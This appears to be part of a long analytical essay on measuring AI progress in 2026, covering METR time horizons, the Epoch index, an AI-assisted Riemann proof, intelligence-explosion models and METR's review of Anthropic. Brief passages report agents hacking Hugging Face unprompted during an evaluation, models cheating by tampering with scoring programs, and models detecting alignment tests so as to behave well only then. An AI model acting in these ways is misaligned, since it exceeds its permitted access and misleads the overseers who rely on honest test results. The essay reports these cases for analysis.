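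Companies' own records make AI look less capable than METR's horizons do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. As *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes, OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

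At a higher standard of 80% success, Naam estimates even shorter horizons on real work, about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools) and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from whom METR timed, because a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

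Naam also argues that the horizon on real tasks is growing much more slowly than forecast. He may be right about the horizon at 80% success, but OpenAI's figures show rapid growth at lower success rates. In October its agents succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the task length at which they succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. AI's ability to complete long tasks some of the time seems to be improving faster than its ability to complete short ones reliably.

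### One number for many tests

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It can't simply average the scores, because different models have taken different tests, and 30% on a hard test can be more impressive than 60% on an easy one. Instead, it estimates a capability C for each model, and for each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, so that the expected score is

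1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare two models that have no test in common as long as other models' scores link their tests.

The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it so that GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

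Naam reports that, among the models METR had tested, an increase of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. A gain of 14 points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and a gain of 16.4 points a year would mean a doubling every 3.7 months. These figures agree well with METR's trend, but they don't independently confirm it, because the five-point rule comes from METR's own measurements.

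A point on the index also has no fixed real-world value. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares capability measures with a thermometer, on which each degree always means the same amount of extra heat. No measure of AI capability has units like that, and a small change in score can mean a huge change in what a model can do, or the reverse. The index is useful for ranking models and noticing when the trend changes, but it can't be used to work out how many points away superintelligence is.

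### The mathematics results of autumn 2026

Mathematics provides some of the best evidence that AI can do what nobody had managed before. In September, OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof appeared correct to mathematicians, but they hadn't fully vetted it by late November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model and warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

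Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician whose proof Williams mentions, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. It states that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of one half. The function is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge said his method also proves a broader version, the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

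An Anthropic mathematician who claims Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis published a four-page note and about 175,000 files of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that even after a successful check, experts still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rely on a hidden assumption. Shortly after the announcement, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99%, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026).

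Two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, have since checked the code. They said they were fully confident that the proof is correct, according to The Guardian, as cited in UA.News' *Two organizations say they verified proof of Riemann hypothesis using Claude AI*. Anthropic has also used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI #196*, which should make it easier for people to study. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, has stricter rules, requiring publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

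The proof is therefore very probably correct, but it is weaker evidence that AI can work alone. Alpöge worked on it for about six weeks and steered Claude towards a promising approach. By his account, Claude contributed far more than he did near the end, and he hadn't yet mastered all the mathematics in the result. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the problem, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find such a proof. He may be right about this proof, but on the same day another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released an incomplete proof after nearly 12 years of work without AI. Masullo's former doctoral adviser considered the draft credible.

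Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A model can try an idea, have a computer check it, and discard it with little lost. It can fail thousands of times, because only the successful attempt ends up in the proof. Most long projects outside mathematics provide less feedback, and mistakes in them do more damage.

### Reliability

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that a graph built on it doesn't address reliability at all. METR's 80% time horizons are much shorter, and comparing them with the 50% horizons gives some idea of how AI fails.

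The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of failure in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In this model, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human, and it can't recover from a failure. Its chance of success therefore falls exponentially with the length of the task. If its 50% horizon is h, it completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/h). That probability is 0.8 when t is h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

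Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes from that figure, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. Opus 4.5's success rate therefore fell to 80% on much shorter tasks than the model predicts, then declined more slowly as tasks got longer. With a constant failure rate, an agent with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would have a 50% horizon of 84 minutes, not 289.

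| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any length | | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as first published | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at most 0.25 |

METR later corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about 12 hours. The ratio for Mythos Preview may be closer to Ord's prediction, but that ratio is only an upper limit because METR couldn't measure the model's 50% horizon accurately.

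OpenAI's data on real tasks also don't fit the constant-failure model. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks should therefore complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI found that they completed 35%.

A likely explanation is that agents have particular weaknesses and don't only make random errors. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A person delegating work can't tell from a task's length whether the agent will manage it.

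Reliability matters for long projects. An agent with an 80% chance of succeeding at each task will complete a project that requires 20 successful tasks about 1% of the time. If it notices every failure and can try each task up to three times, with the same independent chance each time, it will complete the project about 85% of the time. But retrying doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails, and an agent without good judgement may not notice that it has failed.

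An AI might need to be far more than 80% reliable to transform the world alone, and nobody has measured time horizons at that level. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Estimates from the available data differ widely. For Opus 4.5, Ord's model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while extending METR's curve gives about seven seconds.

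Marcus is right that a 50% success rate is inadequate for work in which mistakes have serious consequences. Unreliability matters less when failures do little harm and one success is enough, as in searching for a proof. The same is true of some cyberattacks, if the hacker can keep trying until one attempt works. AI could therefore become dangerous while it is still too unreliable to run a company.

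### Physical reach and opposition

METR's tasks and the tests behind Epoch's index all take place on a computer, so even perfect scores on both wouldn't establish that an AI could build a factory or repair a power line. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis required no laboratory, and IBTimes Australia notes that it has no immediate practical applications. An AI with money could hire people to do physical work, but they could refuse. An owner who already has workers and machines is less vulnerable to such refusals.

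METR's suite also barely tests how AI handles opposition. As Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*, METR itself acknowledged that none of its tasks involve interacting with another autonomous agent and that very few punish mistakes. The time horizon therefore doesn't measure the ability to beat people who are fighting back. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark is almost useless for judging whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten humanity, because software and cybersecurity skills would be useful in a takeover.

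Some evidence comes from outside the benchmarks. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack it. However, Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI contained the agents after identifying them. To defeat a government, an AI would have to do much better, and its opponents would have been warned.

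### How the measurements mislead

METR can only measure a model's time horizon if its suite includes tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its 12-hour estimate came with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee points out. METR had already enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, as METR (2026) reported in January. Even so, it warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which is why its November update needed longer tasks. Marcus notes that a suite can be too easy to measure a model's horizon at 50% success but still hard enough to measure it at 80%.

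The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons to allow for this uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also times only successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's trend is therefore more trustworthy than its figure for any one model, though if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too.

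Scores also depend on the test set-up. METR connects each model to software that gives it tools and manages its work, and limits how much text it can process. METR adjusts this set-up on a small set of practice tasks, because a good model with poor tools can fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, but found no similar speed-up on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools. Developers have focused less on training models for that set-up. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier data for the test, so it might have missed an acceleration.

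Some models also cheat, getting a passing score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. METR searches its results for cheating, and human reviewers decide how to rescore the suspicious runs. Their decision can change the result a lot. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluator drops those runs. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly.

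A November 2026 investigation in METR's *Notes* found that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looked fake. A model that can detect alignment tests could behave well only during them, so a good result is less reassuring, especially to someone who expects an AI like Agent-5.

The choice of tasks probably distorts the picture more than any of these. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Benchmarks tend to use the same kinds of tasks because they are easy to score. The three measures on which Epoch found acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Even in programming, automatic checks accept too much.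 In March METR found that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

The same caveat applies to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at nearly twice their earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate is based on tasks that are easy to verify and that METR thinks it could overstate the real improvement.

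## Testing whether AI is speeding up its own development

If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, this could be the start of an intelligence explosion. It could also be a one-off gain, as when a laboratory buys better microscopes and then works at a new steady pace. The two would look alike for the first year or so. In an intelligence explosion, unlike a one-off gain, each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. A simple model from the economics of research shows when that happens.

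### The feedback model

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of capability developers get from a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. The model assumes that

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·R^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress, and if λ is lower it produces less, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

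(dA/dt)/A = c·R^λ / A^β

If effort stays the same, growth slows as A rises, because researchers have already used the easy ideas. AI companies have avoided this slowdown so far by hiring more people and buying more chips.

If AI does all the research, R no longer depends on hiring. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate a constant times A^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore rises with A if λ is larger than β, which means the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

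The returns parameter r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When λ = 1, integrating the first equation gives A^β proportional to cumulative effort, so doubling that effort multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 2^r.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so it takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous doubling. Here are two cases with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes four months:

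| | r = 1.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.82 | 1.35 |
| Second doubling | 3.3 months | 5.4 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.8 months | 13 months |
| Total time for five doublings (32 times more efficient) | 14 months | 3.3 years |
| Total time for ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | 19 months | 18 years |

With r = 1.4, the equation gives an unlimited number of doublings within about 22 months. That can't happen, because software efficiency must have some limit. We can use the model to predict whether progress will accelerate, but not where it will stop. With r = 0.7, the first two doublings together still take less than ten months, so even a feedback loop that is slowing down would seem very fast at first.

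Researchers can estimate r from history by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. If efficiency doubled seven times while effort doubled five times, r would be 1.4. Epoch AI's researchers estimated about 1.4 for computer vision. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which covers both columns of the table. The estimates are uncertain partly because AI companies hired people and bought chips at the same time, so researchers can't easily tell how much progress came from each.

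### Why chips could break the loop

The distinction between people and chips matters because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple version of the model in which labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic assessment.

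In that version, research effort is the square root of labour times computing power for experiments. If the number of chips is fixed and AI supplies the labour, doubling A doubles the labour but multiplies effort by only about 1.4. The square root halves λ, and therefore r. A field with r = 1.4 would then have an effective r of 0.7, so its progress would slow down, as in the right column of the table, instead of exploding, as in the left.

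More efficient software would ease the problem, since the same chips could then run more experiments. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. So developers have to test some ideas on models nearly as large as their best ones, and those tests won't take less compute if the models keep growing.

Taking the square root may also overstate how much extra labour helps, because it implies that a hundred times more labour always produces ten times more effort, however few chips there are. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, even researchers who think instantly can at most double its pace.

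### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to measure the feedback from inside a company. A small team worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training had become, and figures on computing power, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. The team also saw internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done autonomously, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or its unreleased models.

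The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

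The unreleased models affect this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer models. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. The internal models make that harder to believe, though three is a small sample.

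Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

The drop to 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have learned to use AI in its research better than its rivals have, in which case its own figure is the right one for Anthropic. Or its progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, so that part of the acceleration is catching up. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high. OpenAI's figures point towards a smaller speed-up across the industry. Its internal version of the index has risen only about 17% faster since August 2025 than Epoch's best score has since late 2024. The two indexes aren't identical and the periods overlap, but if OpenAI had also doubled its pace, the difference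 should be larger.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company's AI progress can accelerate because it buys chips faster, which would not be evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR is confident that this does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, because the growth of Anthropic's training compute did not accelerate. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

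Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra notes that this included METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and to say which conclusions depended on it. METR also says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw the full report might reach a different conclusion.

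Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic has mixed incentives when it reports that its research is speeding up. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome the news, but regulators may not.

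Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but it also means that the public is likely to see less of the evidence of feedback as that evidence becomes more convincing.

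Later work by METR may be easier to check. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees about the same access as its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company can remove some details of its models' architecture.

Cotra argues that if METR's figures are right, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute. If compute has kept growing at the same rate, algorithms must account for the whole acceleration, and she estimates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times faster. Improving algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic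 progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the earlier steps, she gets a speed-up in labour of 4 to 9 times.

She then raises this to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The model gives the same result, since keeping efficiency growing at twice the old rate requires research effort to grow twice as fast as before. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

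Cotra's figure depends heavily on the starting estimate. The table below uses her steps, but on the assumptions that AI caused only 80% of the extra pace and that algorithms used to provide half of all progress. It leaves out her last adjustment, for ideas getting harder to find.

| | If progress is 1.9 times faster | If progress is 1.4 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Pace with only AI's share of the increase | 1.7 | 1.3 |
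| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Speed-up in research labour | 6 | 2.7 |

The middle row is comparable with the multipliers in *AI 2027*, which also leave out computing power. A multiplier of 2.4 in October 2026 is roughly on the story's schedule, which rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027. On the lower estimate, Anthropic has only just passed the early 2026 level. thezvi reads METR's report as putting reality several months ahead of the story. But models are far behind the story's prediction for the length of tasks they can complete reliably. If both measurements are right, AI already helps researchers a lot but is much less able to work alone than *AI 2027* predicted.

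METR's interviews support this. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI working on its own can't yet make the most important contributions to training models.

### Why surveys and code counts are weak evidence

Cotra's estimate of about 10 is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls in October, those who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

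The agreement isn't very reassuring. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. Someone who finishes a program 12 times faster may then wait in the same queue for chips as before. People may also count work they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI, such as a nicer chart for an internal meeting.

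People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. This suggests that a programmer's sense of having saved time is a poor measure of time saved. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't suggest that today's models slow anyone down.

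Formal surveys have some of the same problems. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) thought the company's staff survey gave little evidence of the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the lack of detail in the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

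Counts of code don't depend on people's memories, but they measure only part of the job. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate what this implies for research. In every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone sped up each researcher by a factor of more than 2 (Kwa 2026). As a simplified illustration, suppose a researcher's output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code. Then 8 times as much code doubles the output.

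Kwa notes that this result holds only if a line of code is still worth as much as it was before 2025. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, or programs that nobody would have paid a person to write. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

The share of code that AI writes is worse evidence than the amount it writes. The share can rise from 10% to 90% while research speeds up only slightly, if people spend the time they save on checking the code or waiting for experiments. Once it is near 100%, it can barely rise further, even if AI becomes far more useful.

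Anthropic has tried to build a better measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as coding. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a short instruction while a person oversees it. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and AI is at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. No measured area has reached AL5.

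That is a large change in six months, and a series like this is more useful than a single survey. But there is no standard way to measure this, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's own work. The index also measures the share of the work that AI leads, which isn't the same as how fast the work goes. If the remaining 74% includes choosing which experiments to run, those choices could limit the speed of everything else.

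Business Today also reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. This shows how widely the company uses AI, but it is weak evidence of how much useful research the agents produce.

### What Anthropic told the public

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed the public report alongside a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Boston 25 News quotes METR's view that the public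 report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's claim and METR's later estimate seem to conflict partly because they use different baselines. METR compares Anthropic's current pace with Anthropic's past pace, while the risk report compared it with the pace Anthropic would have without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic's pace without AI would be about 1.2, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast. This comparison is rough, because progress might have slowed without AI as ideas got harder to find, which would make AI's contribution larger.

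The exact figure matters because one of Anthropic's commitments depends on it. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, "dramatically accelerated progress" requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic to expect that it will be. AI must also be a plausible cause. Cotra reports that Anthropic, in the document it filed before selling shares, said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks it already has.

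She may be right, but METR's figure isn't quite enough to show it. The policy uses the fastest earlier period as its baseline, and METR's baseline may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic improved 20% faster than that in some earlier period, a rate of 1.9 would become about 1.6. On the other hand, the threshold also covers progress that Anthropic expects, and the company has seen all the evidence it removed from METR's report. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands on the policy.

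### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, r could still be below 1. The two-column table assumed that AI already does all the research. Until it does, AI adds research effort in two ways, by getting better at the tasks it already does and by taking over tasks from people. Taking over tasks can speed up progress for a while whatever the value of r. Once no tasks are left to take over, AI can add effort only by getting better at the ones it has, and r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Several years of acceleration could therefore end in an explosion or in a slowdown.

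Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper on this problem in a METR note in July. The paper models how AI may accelerate AI research and also addresses whether the feedback could become self-sustaining. METR's assessment of Anthropic mostly provides evidence about the acceleration.

Ramez Naam, who doubted METR's time horizons, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI's feedback into its own development would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that AI can do only short pieces of real research, that each gain in capability produces a smaller gain in speed, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

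METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, is a good reply to his last point, at least for Anthropic. The best reply to the calculation is that the strength of the loop depends partly on how much of the research AI can do, and Anthropic's index suggests that this share is rising quickly. A loop that looks weak while people do most of the work may become much stronger once AI takes over more of it. But this reply doesn't address diminishing returns or the cost of chips, which would remain even after full automation. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

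Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make an economic argument, which the economist Noah Smith summarises on his blog Noahpinion. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each further unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. After estimating a model of self-improvement, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

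It doesn't rule out an explosion, though. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, as it is in both columns of the table. An explosion fails only if they get harder to find faster than AI adds research effort, which depends on the size of β compared with λ. Past spending is also an imperfect guide, because much of it went to human researchers, and AI could make research labour very cheap. It wouldn't do the same for chips, so Garicano and Imas's argument is strongest if computing power is the constraint.

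The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues for an intelligence explosion by comparing AI research with mathematics. As Smith quotes him, AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem because developers could check its answers and let it practise thousands of times. Patel thinks AI research can be checked and practised in the same way. He also says AI works about 10 times as fast as people and never stops, so one automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human.

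As a measure of labour, 50 is reasonable. A week has 168 hours, about four times a normal working week, and 10 times 4 is 40. But in Cotra's version of the model, 50 times the labour with the same chips gives only about 7 times the research effort. That gain would still be very large, though it would shrink further as the easy ideas ran out.

The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it looks. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but checking an idea for training models often requires training one. Some research can't be scored automatically, such as designing evaluations, which models did badly in METR's tests. Patel's argument works best for the parts of AI research where a small, quick experiment has a clear result, such as making a program run faster on the same chip.

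METR looked for the limits that Naam, Garicano and Imas expect, and found no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would seriously hold back further progress in the next 12 months. This is the strongest evidence against the sceptics, because METR had internal figures that they lacked. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic also removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

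Smith doubts that the debate over an intelligence explosion matters as much as people think. He expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, even at the current steady pace. He may be right, but how quickly AI gets there still matters for judging between the Distributed and Decisive scenarios, because it determines how much advantage a lead of a few months gives.

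## Measuring how widely AI capability is spread

The advantage of a few months' lead depends partly on what the leader has that its followers lack. Four things can be spread among many actors or held by a few: access to a model, possession of its weights (the trained parameters), computing power, and the right to decide what the model does.

Suppose a hospital's doctors use a chatbot through a website. The hospital has access, but the developer decides what the model does. If the hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented chips, it has the weights and can decide what the model does, though the chips' owner could stop renting to it. If it buys the chips, outsiders can't easily switch the model off. Even then, the hospital has far too little computing power to train a better model, so it depends on someone else for the next one.

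### Access without control

OpenAI's products have around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These people can use the models but don't control them. OpenAI can change how a model answers, refuse some requests, ban a user or withdraw the model. If another billion people signed up, one company would still make those decisions. Users have some influence because they can leave for a competitor.

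A country, like an individual user, can depend on AI companies for access. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that these companies could cut weaker states off from models, data or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. But governments can also constrain the companies. After Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even though US forces were using its model in operations in Iran. Segal thinks it is unsettled whether companies or the state will govern AI in the United States. He has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command in China, so five Chinese companies with good models may amount to fewer than five independent decision-makers.

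Publishing a model's weights spreads control over it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what the developer permanently gives up: monitoring how people use the model, improving its safeguards, choosing who has access and withdrawing it. Users get a model that nobody can change or retire without their consent, and they can remove its safeguards.

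Thousands of organisations may control their own copies of an open-weight model and still depend on a handful of companies to release the next one. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that the open-weight models people discussed used to be almost all Meta's, but that over the past year they had all come from China. Companies also change their minds about openness. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but Meta has since moved towards closed ones, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts.

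### How far open-weight models trail

In 2026, several organisations estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), AISI, and Epoch AI in *Open-weight models*.

| Estimate | What the tests covered | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
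| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | A suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July | Overall capability | 6 months |
| AISI, July | Cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |

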